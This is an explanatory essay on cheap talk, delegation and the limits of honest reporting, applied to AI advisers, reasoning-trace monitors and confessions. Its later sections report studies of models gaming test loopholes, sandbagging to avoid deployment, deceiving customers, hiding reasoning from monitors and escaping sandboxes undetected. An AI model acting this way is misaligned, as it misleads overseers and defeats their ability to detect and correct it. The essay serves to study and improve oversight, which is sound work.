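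The outcome changes if the principal learns faster than the agent. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) pair a learning agent with a principal that always knows the agent's current reporting policy and responds as well as possible. They prove that, unless the bias is tiny, play never settles at any equilibrium of the standard game. In their simulations, with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the agent sends the same report for all the highest states. In lower states, it keeps learning to send the report of a slightly higher state, so the meaning of each report keeps changing. The principal tracks these changes and can tell most of the lower states apart. Both players do better than in the best equilibrium.

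The bound from Crawford and Sobel's theory therefore depends on how quickly the principal adapts to changes in the agent's code. Calvano and colleagues expect a principal that lags behind the agent to learn less, and the cycle might then collapse into babbling, but they have not tested this.

### Language models with a stated bias

The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues has language models play the agent. Each prompt gave a state between 0 and 1, the model's bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message to the principal. The full study covers eight models and 39,569 calls. The original, pre-registered run made 12,000 calls to four models without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

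No person or model played the principal. A statistical program, the decoder, learned from four fifths of a model's messages how the stated numbers related to the true states, and then turned the remaining messages into actions. The researchers divided both the states and the actions into 20 equal bins, computed the mutual information between the two, and divided it by the entropy of the state's bin. A value of 1 means that the report reveals the state's bin completely, and 0 means babbling. Since 20 equal bins hold 4.32 bits, the values convert directly into bits:

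| Bias b | Models | Best equilibrium | Models, in bits | Best equilibrium, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 4.15 | 2.29 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 3.92 | 1.41 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 3.52 | 0.79 |

(The equilibrium figures are slightly lower than the entropies given earlier for the same biases, because some bins straddle the border between two intervals. The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required message format in 16.4% of its calls.)

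The models hardly ever reported intervals, and instead announced the state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.50, a typical message would be "0.62". With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. A principal who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state. With a bias of 0.12, the agent's median loss was 0.0163, of which the square of the bias accounts for 0.0144, so the principal's squared error was probably about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

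Some of Cai and Wang's students used the same code, naming the action they wanted. But the students mixed it with other codes, which made their reports much harder to read. The models used it almost uniformly, whether the prompt told them to maximize their payoff or stressed honesty.

### Hints, and a decoder that misread the answers

To investigate whether the models failed to find the equilibrium or found it but did not use it, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model that the equilibrium divides the range into intervals, and how many there are. The model still had to work out the borders. The researchers then checked the text of each message for an interval that matched the theory.

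| Model | Messages stating a correct interval, with the right number as a hint | Messages stating a correct interval, with a wrong number as a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without extended reasoning | at most 0.5% | 0% |

The ranges cover the four biases. The wrong hint gave a number of intervals that was two too high and impossible at every bias tested. At b = 0.12, for example, four intervals would require the first to have a negative length. Working out the borders should reveal the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes detected it and stated the true intervals despite the hint. GPT-5.5 mostly used the wrong number and sent bare labels such as "Interval 9".

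Some reasoning models can produce the equilibrium when prompted, but it is unclear whether they derive it or recall it, since the formula for the borders is standard and was probably in their training data. The researchers also had not planned to test for a split between the two groups of models, because they added the reasoning models after the pre-registered run.

The first analysis of the hint experiment had led to the opposite conclusion. The planned decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. That worked for messages such as "0.62", but with the hint, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The decoder read these as 7 and 0.51 on a single scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-part division in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder found only two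 intervals and a normalized value of 0.170. A corrected decoder that treated each type of message separately found six intervals and a value of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529.

A low score may therefore mean that the agent said little or that the decoder misread its messages. A decoder that used only sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, made the same mistake with the plain numbers and scored nearly full disclosure as near-babbling. Reading the messages revealed the error, which was not visible from the statistics alone.

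### Why the models had no reason to be vague

This benchmark doesn't show that language models are honest advisers, because the decoder had already learned how each model reported before it chose any action. If a model added 0.12 to every state, the decoder subtracted 0.12, so adding a larger constant would not have changed the action. Reporting only intervals would have made the principal's actions less accurate, which hurts the agent too. At b = 0.04, an agent that reveals everything loses 0.0016 on average, while one that plays the best equilibrium loses 0.0148. The hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

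The models were thus like the warehouse adviser who commits to a reporting policy before visiting the site and does best by revealing everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat AI advice as cheap talk, but their decoder rewards a reporting policy as if the model had committed to it.

A model could still have gained by telling a bigger lie in a single report, and in the theory this incentive destroys this simple code. But the models had no chance to discover that gain, because each call in the benchmark was separate and they never learned what the principal did with their messages.

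The models' bias was also stated only in a prompt. The students earned more money if they played well, whereas the models gained nothing from a higher payoff. A model trained with rewards for moving the principal's action upward might behave quite differently. The largest bias tested was 0.12, so the benchmark has no data at 0.25 and above, where the theory predicts that a single report conveys nothing useful.

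### Other studies of models that can mislead

Several other 2026 studies found language models much less reliable, but most tested promises about what a model would do, while the benchmark tested reports of facts. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six standard games. The experimenters chose and publicly announced an intended move for each player, and the model then chose its real move in private. The models broke the announced promise in 56.6% of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so, though they had not made these promises themselves.

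In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, a 2026 study of a sustainability game, models wrote their own declarations of what they intended to do, and some were false. The models deceived more when told that deception was allowed, and their lies were less effective when there was a record of each player's past actions. Messages can also change what models do when neither side has a hidden fact to report. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small models exchange a sentence before each round of a repeated game, and the rate at which the models switched between actions fell from 63.8% to 18.9%.

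*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the study closest to the principal's problem, tests eighteen models as customer-service agents for companies whose interests conflict with the customer's. It counts a false statement as deception only after checking that the model knows what the customer is entitled to. Some models deceived customers without being told to, and the amount of deception varied widely between model families and types of business. Further training for honesty reduced it. A conflict of interest can therefore be enough to produce false reports of fact, at least in conversations that resemble real work more than a numbers game does.

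### A test in which vagueness pays

Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would next test models in settings where vague reports raise the model's payoff. One way is to keep a principal that reads reports correctly and give the model the payoff of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who always wants a conviction. The model would advise on many cases, and the principal would learn the truth after each one. The principal would convict on a report of "guilty" as long as at least half of such reports had been right. If 30% of defendants were guilty, as in the prosecutor example, the model could get twice as many convictions as it would by reporting honestly if it also called three in seven innocent defendants guilty.

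The share of innocent defendants that the model calls guilty would measure, without a decoder, how far the model had moved from honesty toward the policy that is best for itself.

The model would also have to acquire the bias through training that rewards each conviction, and researchers could compare it with a copy that only reads about the bias in its prompt. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) has already used reinforcement learning to train a persuading model against a fixed listening model. A fixed listener is a poor stand-in for the principal, because the agent can profit indefinitely from the listener's wrong beliefs. The principal should keep learning, and the experiment should vary its learning speed, which appears to separate the settled equilibria of Condorelli and Furlan from the more informative cycles of Calvano and colleagues. Unfamiliar payoffs and odds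 would make it harder for a model to recall the answer from a textbook.

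## What the limits mean for reports and reasoning traces from AI systems

Most current language models write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, shows an overseer the agent's working notes, which the warehouse board never saw. Developers often have a second model, the monitor, read these notes and flag misconduct. A trace starts out different from a report because the model writes it to get a task done, not to influence a reader. But an overseer can still learn only what the model writes down and the monitor can understand.

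### How many bits a monitor needs

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring with four variables: the prompt X, the trace Z, the output O, and the attribute Y that the overseer wants to detect, such as whether a program merely memorizes the answers to known tests. The trace depends on the prompt, the output depends on the prompt and the trace, and the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output.

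They compare two ideal monitors that both know exactly how the model behaves. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the trace. If δ is the difference in how often they are right, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is conditional mutual information, the average amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about the attribute for someone who has already read the prompt. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

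Suppose half of a model's programs cheat and the prompt gives no hint of which ones. A monitor that sees only the prompt is right 50% of the time. To be right 70% of the time, it needs a trace that carries at least 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats about cheating, or 0.03 bits. A sharper form of the same inequality, with √(I/2) on the right-hand side, raises this minimum to about four times as much, or 0.12 bits. A trace that points to the correct answer 70% of the time also carries 0.12 bits.

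Either figure is tiny compared with the capacity of a reasoning trace. A perfect answer to a yes-or-no question takes at most 1 bit, while a trace of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 16,600 bits. Limited channel capacity is therefore very unlikely to stop an overseer from detecting misconduct. The overseer is much more likely to fail because the model never writes down the relevant information, or because the monitor can't interpret it.

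Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when misconduct is rare. If one program in 1,000 cheats, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, so access to a trace can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, instead multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that never flags anything then scores zero, and one that gets 90% of each kind right scores 0.81. If only one program in 1,000 cheated, the second monitor would still raise about 111 false alarms for every cheating program it caught.

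### Why an informative trace can still be useless

Because the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output, a trace can carry information about the attribute only by carrying information about the output. Anwar and colleagues split the latter into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is what the trace reveals about the attribute, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. If the left side is zero, the trace is useless to the monitor. But the left side can be large while the first term is zero, so a trace can reveal a lot about the output and nothing about the attribute.

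For example, suppose a model can write a program with either a loop or a recursive function, and can either solve the problem properly or memorize the test answers, with all four combinations equally likely. If the trace shows only whether the model chose a loop or recursion, it provides one bit of information about the output but none about whether the model cheated.

This qualifies an encouraging finding by Emmons and colleagues, whom Anwar and colleagues cite, that traces are easier to monitor when the model needs them to solve the task. A trace the model needs must carry information about the output, but that information may be irrelevant to what the overseer wants to detect. A trace can also carry information about the output without being needed, for instance if the model writes it to justify an answer it has already reached.

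Under this framework, an overseer who can see the output and judge it perfectly gains nothing from the trace, because the attribute depends only on the output. In practice, traces are useful because an overseer may want to stop an action before it happens, and because cheating may be easier to spot in a page of notes than in a thousand lines of code. The second advantage comes from saving effort rather than gaining information, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves it out. They are also unsure whether their framework applies to questions about the model itself, such as whether it realizes that someone is testing it.

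### Where real monitors lose accuracy

A real monitor does not know exactly how the model behaves. Anwar and colleagues prove that its accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the trace. A monitor has this gap if, for example, it cannot follow a model's private shorthand. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the attribute even if it knew the output. A monitor makes this error if it understands that the program will memorize the test answers but doesn't count this as cheating. If the two add up to 0.02 nats, the monitor can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the ideal one, which would eliminate the gain in the earlier example.

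The information gap and elicitation error have different remedies. An overseer can narrow the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's traces and the outputs that followed. An overseer can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, giving it more time to think or defining the misconduct more clearly. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

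A model that monitors its own traces has no information gap, because it predicts its own outputs exactly as well as it produces them. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result, that a model trained to write coded traces is its own best monitor. But their framework leaves out incentives. An overseer who uses a copy of the model as the monitor has to trust the verdict of a second agent with the same goals as the first.

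### Paying for informative traces

A model's incentives when writing a reasoning trace depend on its training. If developers reward the model whenever the monitor finds nothing wrong, the trace becomes a report to a principal, and the model acquires a bias toward looking innocent. Anwar and colleagues measured how much this weakens monitoring and tested a remedy.

Their remedy is an extra reward for traces that carry information about the output. For each prompt, the model produces 16 traces and outputs. The reward for each one rises with

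log (probability of the output given its own trace / average probability of that output over all 16 traces)

If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own trace and 0.2 on average across the 16 traces, the result is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The result can't exceed 4 bits, because the output's own trace is one of the 16. The method needs no monitor and no examples of misconduct. But it doesn't target any particular attribute, so the added information may not be the kind the overseer wants.

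The three main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each task had a deliberate loophole. A separate judge model scored how completely the finished models' traces explained their answers, from 0 to 4:

| Task | Loophole | Task reward only | With reward for satisfying the monitor | With the information reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
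| Short Python programs | The model sees two of the three tests | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Hard math problems | Any negative answer passes | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Translating theorems into the proof language Lean | Any statement that compiles passes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

On the math and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the model's reward did not depend on the monitor. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor lowered accuracy further on all three tasks. Adding the information reward kept accuracy high. With this reward, the model stopped exploiting the loophole in the programming task and never began to in the math task. It still cheated in the Lean task, but less.

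The table shows that a fluent, detailed trace can leave out the one bit that the overseer needs, so how thorough a trace looks is an unreliable way to judge it. On the programming and math tasks, traces became more complete when the model had to satisfy the monitor, but the monitor became less accurate. Every group of traces also scored at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility.

The information reward is only a proxy for what the overseer wants, and how well it tracks that goal varies by task. When the model had to satisfy the monitor, the rank correlation between the information measure and the monitor's accuracy was 0.93 on the programming task and 0.87 on the math task, but −0.1 on the Lean task.

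Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a model would game the reward if told about it. They trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and, in one version, told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information measure rose by about a quarter. A judge model flagged deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of cases, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward. The increase in repetition suggests that more caution is needed, because it shows how readily a model changes its trace when told what the evaluator rewards.

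In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used the same idea as a separate stage at the end of training. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The *Technical primer* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which others can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, the institute warned that monitorability was likely to decline. In December, after months of pre-release tests on models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends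 on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, solved math problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests show what models can do when instructed, but the institute gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

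An overseer who can't rely on the trace can still watch what a model does. AISI tested this by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions.

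Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied where the change comes from in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Reasoning without a trace improves with some changes in architecture and as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, or 3 bits. Control over the trace can grow with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had published research titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

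Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that scaling models up will make them harder to monitor through their traces. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence on perplexity and draws the same conclusion. If that is right, the problem will be hard to avoid, because the first stage of training is designed to lower perplexity.

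If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, its trace must carry information about the output, whatever the model's goals. This no longer holds once the model can do the work internally. In Anwar and colleagues' framework, if the trace carries no information about the attribute, the bound on δ is zero, and even an ideal monitor gains nothing by reading it. The channel's capacity is unchanged, but what the overseer learns from it now depends on the model's goals.

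Models also respond to being monitored. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored, and Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation. A monitor's score in such a test may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do when the model believes nobody is reading.

### Self-reports with their own reward

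An overseer can also simply ask the model what it did. The obvious problem is that a model with something to hide may have been rewarded for hiding it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this. After the model has answered, it receives a request for a second output, the confession, which lists the instructions it should have followed and says whether it followed them. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score for the main answer ignores it:

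total reward = R(answer) + H(confession)

Only the second reward, H, depends on what the model confesses, so a model that cheated keeps the reward from cheating and also earns H for admitting it.

This removes the bias from the report, so the reward for honesty does not have to outweigh that bias. The charge that canceled the flood-wall adviser's private gain worked the same way.

The reward model that judges confessions can make mistakes, so a model could try to fool it too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually still get more reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time, so the model gets more reward on the task by cheating. Suppose also that denying the cheating in its confession would fool the judge 50% of the time. Admitting it and pointing to the evidence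 gets more reward if the judge accepts a true admission more than 50% of the time, which it should when the model can show exactly what it did.

OpenAI tested this by training a model on writing tasks with strict word counts, using a weaker model to judge both its answers and its confessions. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit that in its answers. The judge got worse at spotting wrong word counts as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

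The argument is weaker when a denial is hard to check. The judge has to reward honest models for saying that they followed the rules, and a model that broke them can say the same thing. If the judge cannot tell a good answer from a well-disguised bad one, it will accept false denials about as often as true ones. If it accepts 95% of denials, admitting a violation earns more reward on average only when the judge accepts more than 95% of admissions. Admissions of blatant cheating can easily meet that threshold because the evidence is visible, but a model's reasons for giving a poor answer are much harder to prove.

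The results fit this pattern. OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct. That appears to be a share of all cases, so if the model misbehaved in 40% of them, it would have left about 11% of its misconduct unconfessed. Most of the failures came from confusion about the instructions. In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, results on one test got worse after training. The test checked whether the model would underperform on purpose when told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The trained model often admitted that it submitted wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay under the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline.

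It is unclear how much of the improvement is honesty. Barak and colleagues found the biggest change in cases where the untrained model said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved and the trained model said plainly that it had. A model that was never concealing anything could make that change by examining its own work more carefully. A convincing test would start with a model that lies when asked about its misbehavior.

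Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, come closer to that test. They trained models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. A model without this training lied under the same questioning, and its answers gave an F1 score of 0 for detecting the objectives. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The trained models scored 0.98, and their answers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective. The training clearly changed what the models revealed about a subject it had not covered.

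*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model does that work, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers.

None of these methods separates a report from its consequences outside training. Developers who learn from a confession that a model cheats will want to block the answer or retrain the model. A model whose only goal is its training reward has no reason to avoid those consequences, but one that has acquired the goal of being deployed or of keeping its current goals does, and its bias returns however carefully the developers separated the two scores. OpenAI's promise not to hold a confession against the model covers only the reward and, like any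 principal's commitment, is hardest to keep when the report contains something important.

OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model had produced no reasoning trace. A confession also comes from the same weights as the answer, so it may draw on information that an outside monitor could never work out. But it covers only what the overseer thought to ask about, while a trace can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors confessions in addition to traces or instead of them, detection improved on some tests, but on many tests monitors did better with the trace.

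### Telling the model what people want

The limits also apply to information passing from people to models. Developers train models on human feedback, such as a rater's choice between two answers. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats this feedback as a channel with two stages. A person first turns what they want into a judgment, then expresses the judgment as a visible signal. By the data-processing inequality, the signal can carry no more information about what the person wants than the lower-capacity stage allows. Cao suspects that this is usually the first stage, because people have limited time and attention for forming judgments.

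The theorem considers M equally likely things that the person might want. Each has an action that suits it, with a loss of at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Any action that the learner takes for the wrong target costs at least ε + Δ. If the feedback has a capacity of C bits, Fano's inequality gives

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

With 1,024 possible targets and 3 bits of feedback, the minimum expected loss is 0.6 if every wrong action has a loss of 1, as in the example of the board and its site plans. If every wrong action has a loss of 0.5, the minimum is 0.3.

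Cao also gives an upper bound on the loss that depends on the same capacity, and concludes that adding labels alone cannot reduce the loss below the minimum. Once the useful signal uses all of the channel's capacity, further optimization tends to fit quirks of the feedback. Cao notes that this is consistent with reports of models that flatter their users or exploit their reward. But those behaviors may have other explanations, and the paper does not measure the capacity of any actual rater.

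The theorem's claim about labels applies when the learner has to pick an action after one round of feedback about a newly drawn target. More training data can teach the learner to interpret that feedback, but can't add information to it. Extra labels can add information if the person wants the same thing throughout and thinks about it anew each time. Four rounds of 3 bits can then carry up to 12 bits, more than the 10 needed to identify one target among 1,024. If the person thinks about it once and repeats the same judgment four times, the total stays at 3 bits.

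Two other assumptions make the bound pessimistic. It treats all targets as equally likely, but a model trained on a large part of the internet already contains much information about what people tend to want. It also assumes that every wrong action is clearly worse than the right one, but many human goals overlap enough for one action to serve several of them.

Cao's bound, like Shannon's, comes from the limited capacity of a channel. The person giving feedback wants the model to understand, so better questions or more time to think can help, and a wider channel would solve the problem. By contrast, an overseer who reads a model's output to answer a yes-or-no question about misconduct needs at most 1 bit. The channel can easily carry that bit, but the model may have no incentive to supply it, and a wider channel would not change that.

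Whatever people fail to convey about their goals may remain as a difference between what they want and what the model wants, and that difference is the bias that limits honest reporting. In the cheap-talk model with a uniform state, each extra bit in the report requires a bias about four times smaller. If the goal is a single number and each bit of feedback halves the remaining error, people would have to convey two more bits about the goal to get one more bit in the report. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the cheap-talk formula assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias, and a developer who knew the remaining error exactly would correct it.

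## Asking for a report or delegating the decision

A principal who can't get an agent to reveal a fact can still benefit from the agent's knowledge of it by letting the agent decide. Suppose again that the right warehouse budget lies anywhere between 0 and 20 million dollars and that the adviser wants 3 million extra. If the board asks for a report, the adviser can credibly say only whether the right budget is above or below 4 million, and the board's average squared error is 17.3. If the board lets the adviser set the budget, it is always 3 million too high, and the squared error is 9.

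The adviser has told the board nothing in advance, yet the budget follows every change in the right figure. The board can work out that figure afterward by subtracting 3 million from the budget, but it must not act on what it finds. An adviser who expected the board to cut 13 million to 10 million would set 16 million, and the budget would become another unverified report. Delegation therefore needs commitment, as quotas do. Wolitzky points out that delegation makes more outcomes possible than cheap talk because the principal no longer has to respond in the way it likes best at the time.

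A principal who can limit the agent's choice can always do at least as well as by asking for a report, because it can permit only the actions it would have taken after each report. If the board allows only budgets of 2 million and 12 million, the adviser chooses between them exactly as it would have chosen between reporting "below 4" and "above 4". The principal then has to find the best list of permitted actions.

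### Where to put the cap

Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977. The principal picks a set of permitted actions, and the agent, who knows the state, takes the one it likes best. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts Holmström's proof that with a uniform state, squared losses and a constant bias, the best set for the principal is an interval. If the agent wants to push the action upward, only the upper end of the interval matters, so the principal only needs to cap the action.

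A cap makes the agent take the same action in every state above some θ̂. The principal wants that action to equal the average of those states, which gives the condition

θ̂ + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂]

where the right-hand side is the average state above θ̂. For a uniform state between 0 and 1, that average is (1 + θ̂)/2, so θ̂ is 1 − 2b and the cap is 1 − b. With a bias of 3 million, the board caps the budget at 17 million. The cap binds when the right figure is above 14 million, and 17 is the average of the figures from 14 to 20.

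Below 1 − 2b, the squared error is b², as under full delegation. Above it, the action starts out b too high and ends up b too low, which averages b²/3. The total is

b²(1 − 2b) + (b²/3)(2b) = b² − (4/3)b³

For the warehouse, the cap lowers the average squared miss from 9 to 7.2.

| Bias b | Deciding alone | Asking, best equilibrium | Delegating without limits | Delegating with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
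| 0.01 | 0.0833 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0833 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0833 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

In this model, whenever a report can convey anything useful, the principal does better by fully delegating the decision than by asking for a report. Delegating gives an error of b². Asking gives a larger error because, with N intervals, their unequal lengths alone add b²(N² − 1)/3, which is at least b² when N is two or more. For small biases, the error from asking is about b/3, so at b = 0.01 it is about 33 times the error from delegating.

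Full delegation becomes worse than deciding alone when b² exceeds 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. Capped delegation remains better than deciding alone up to a bias of 1/2, where the cap has fallen to 0.5 and the agent has no useful discretion left. At every bias below 1/2, it also beats every form of communication. Even with the best mediator, the error is at least b(1 − b)/3, and the error under capped delegation is lower than that by b(1 − 2b)²/3.

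Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking with delegating in a more general setting and found that the principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. For example, if the warehouse board already knew that the right figure lay between 9 and 11 million, it could set 10 million itself with an average squared miss of only 0.33, and it would do worse by giving control to an adviser who adds 3 million.

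Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who fears a veto proposes what will pass, which makes the proposal follow the facts less closely. Sometimes the principal does best to give control to an intermediary. Suppose the adviser wants 5 million extra, which makes a direct report useless, and the board hands the decision to a deputy who wants 2.5 million extra. The deputy's goals are close enough to the adviser's for a report of "high" or "low" to be credible. The board's average squared miss is then 20.8, compared with 25 if the adviser decides. Capping the adviser at 15 million would reduce it to 16.7, so in this example the board should use the deputy only if it can't enforce a cap.

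### When a cap is the wrong shape

A cap is not always the best limit. If the board forbids budgets between 12 and 14 million, an adviser who wants 12.5 million sets 12, which is 2.5 million above the right figure, and one who wants 13.5 million sets 14, which is 3.5 million above it. The squared errors add up to 18.5, slightly more than the 18 without the gap. But if advisers want 12.5 million much more often than 13.5 million, the gap helps the board on average.

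Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out when an interval is best for a principal who cannot use payments, and showed that this holds when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. For a constant bias, Ball and Gao use a simple sufficient condition on how the probability density f of the state falls:

f′(θ)/f(θ) > −1/b

The density must never fall as fast as a curve that loses 63% of its height over a distance equal to the bias b, so a smaller bias allows a steeper fall. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that permitting just two actions can be best if the bias changes quickly with the state.

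Ball and Gao study the case where the agent must first pay to find out the state. An adviser who skips the site survey would set the budget at 13 million, 3 million above the average figure. If the board forbids budgets around 13 million, the adviser has more reason to do the survey. To give an unbiased adviser the same incentive, the board would have to forbid budgets around 10 million, its own favorite when nobody has done a survey. For some costs of information, the board therefore prefers a slightly biased adviser to an unbiased one.

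### A small chance of a very large bias

So far the board has known the adviser's bias. Now suppose that 95% of advisers want 0.8 million extra (b = 0.04), 5% want 20 million extra (b = 1), and the board can't tell the two kinds apart.

| Arrangement | Error if every adviser has b = 0.04 | Error if 5% have b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Asking | 0.0132 | 0.0209 |
| Delegating without limits | 0.0016 | 0.0515 |
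| Delegating with the best cap | 0.0015 | 0.0123 |

Full delegation was about eight times better than asking, but with extreme advisers included it is more than twice as bad. These advisers set budgets of up to 40 million, and their 5% of cases account for nearly all of the error. When the board asks instead, the most an extreme adviser can do is claim that the right figure is in the highest range. The board accounts for the chance that this claim is false and sets a budget of 14.3 million, the most that a lie can obtain. Asking limits the damage in this way because the principal only takes actions that its own beliefs support.

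A cap gives delegation similar protection. The best cap falls from 19.2 to 16.3 million because the cases that reach it now include some with extreme advisers, where the right figure may be anything. Capped delegation is again better than asking for a report, but its error is about eight times what it was when every adviser was nearly loyal.

*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that if the principal's utility is concave enough, so that large misses hurt it disproportionately, the best contract is a single cap for everyone. In that case, the board cannot do better by offering different terms to different advisers.

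To calculate the cap of 16.3 million, the board must know the odds of meeting an extreme adviser. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows only that the bias is upward and no larger than some limit. The rule that does best in the worst case involves some randomness, and it is the same rule the principal would use if the agent were certain to have the largest possible bias. This caution can add a lot of error when the true bias is small. With a uniform state, a board that plans for a bias of 1/2 or more would set a plain cap of 10 million. If every adviser wants only 0.8 million extra, that cap leaves an error of 0.0424, compared with 0.0015 under a cap set for their true bias.

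*Robust Delegation*, by Alonso, Gan and Hu, also judges rules by their worst case, but finds that uncertainty about the agent's preferences can justify more discretion, including permission to take actions that would never be best for the principal. It finds that when the action is a single number, the best rule always lets the agent choose any action within an interval.

### Limits that hold and losses that jump

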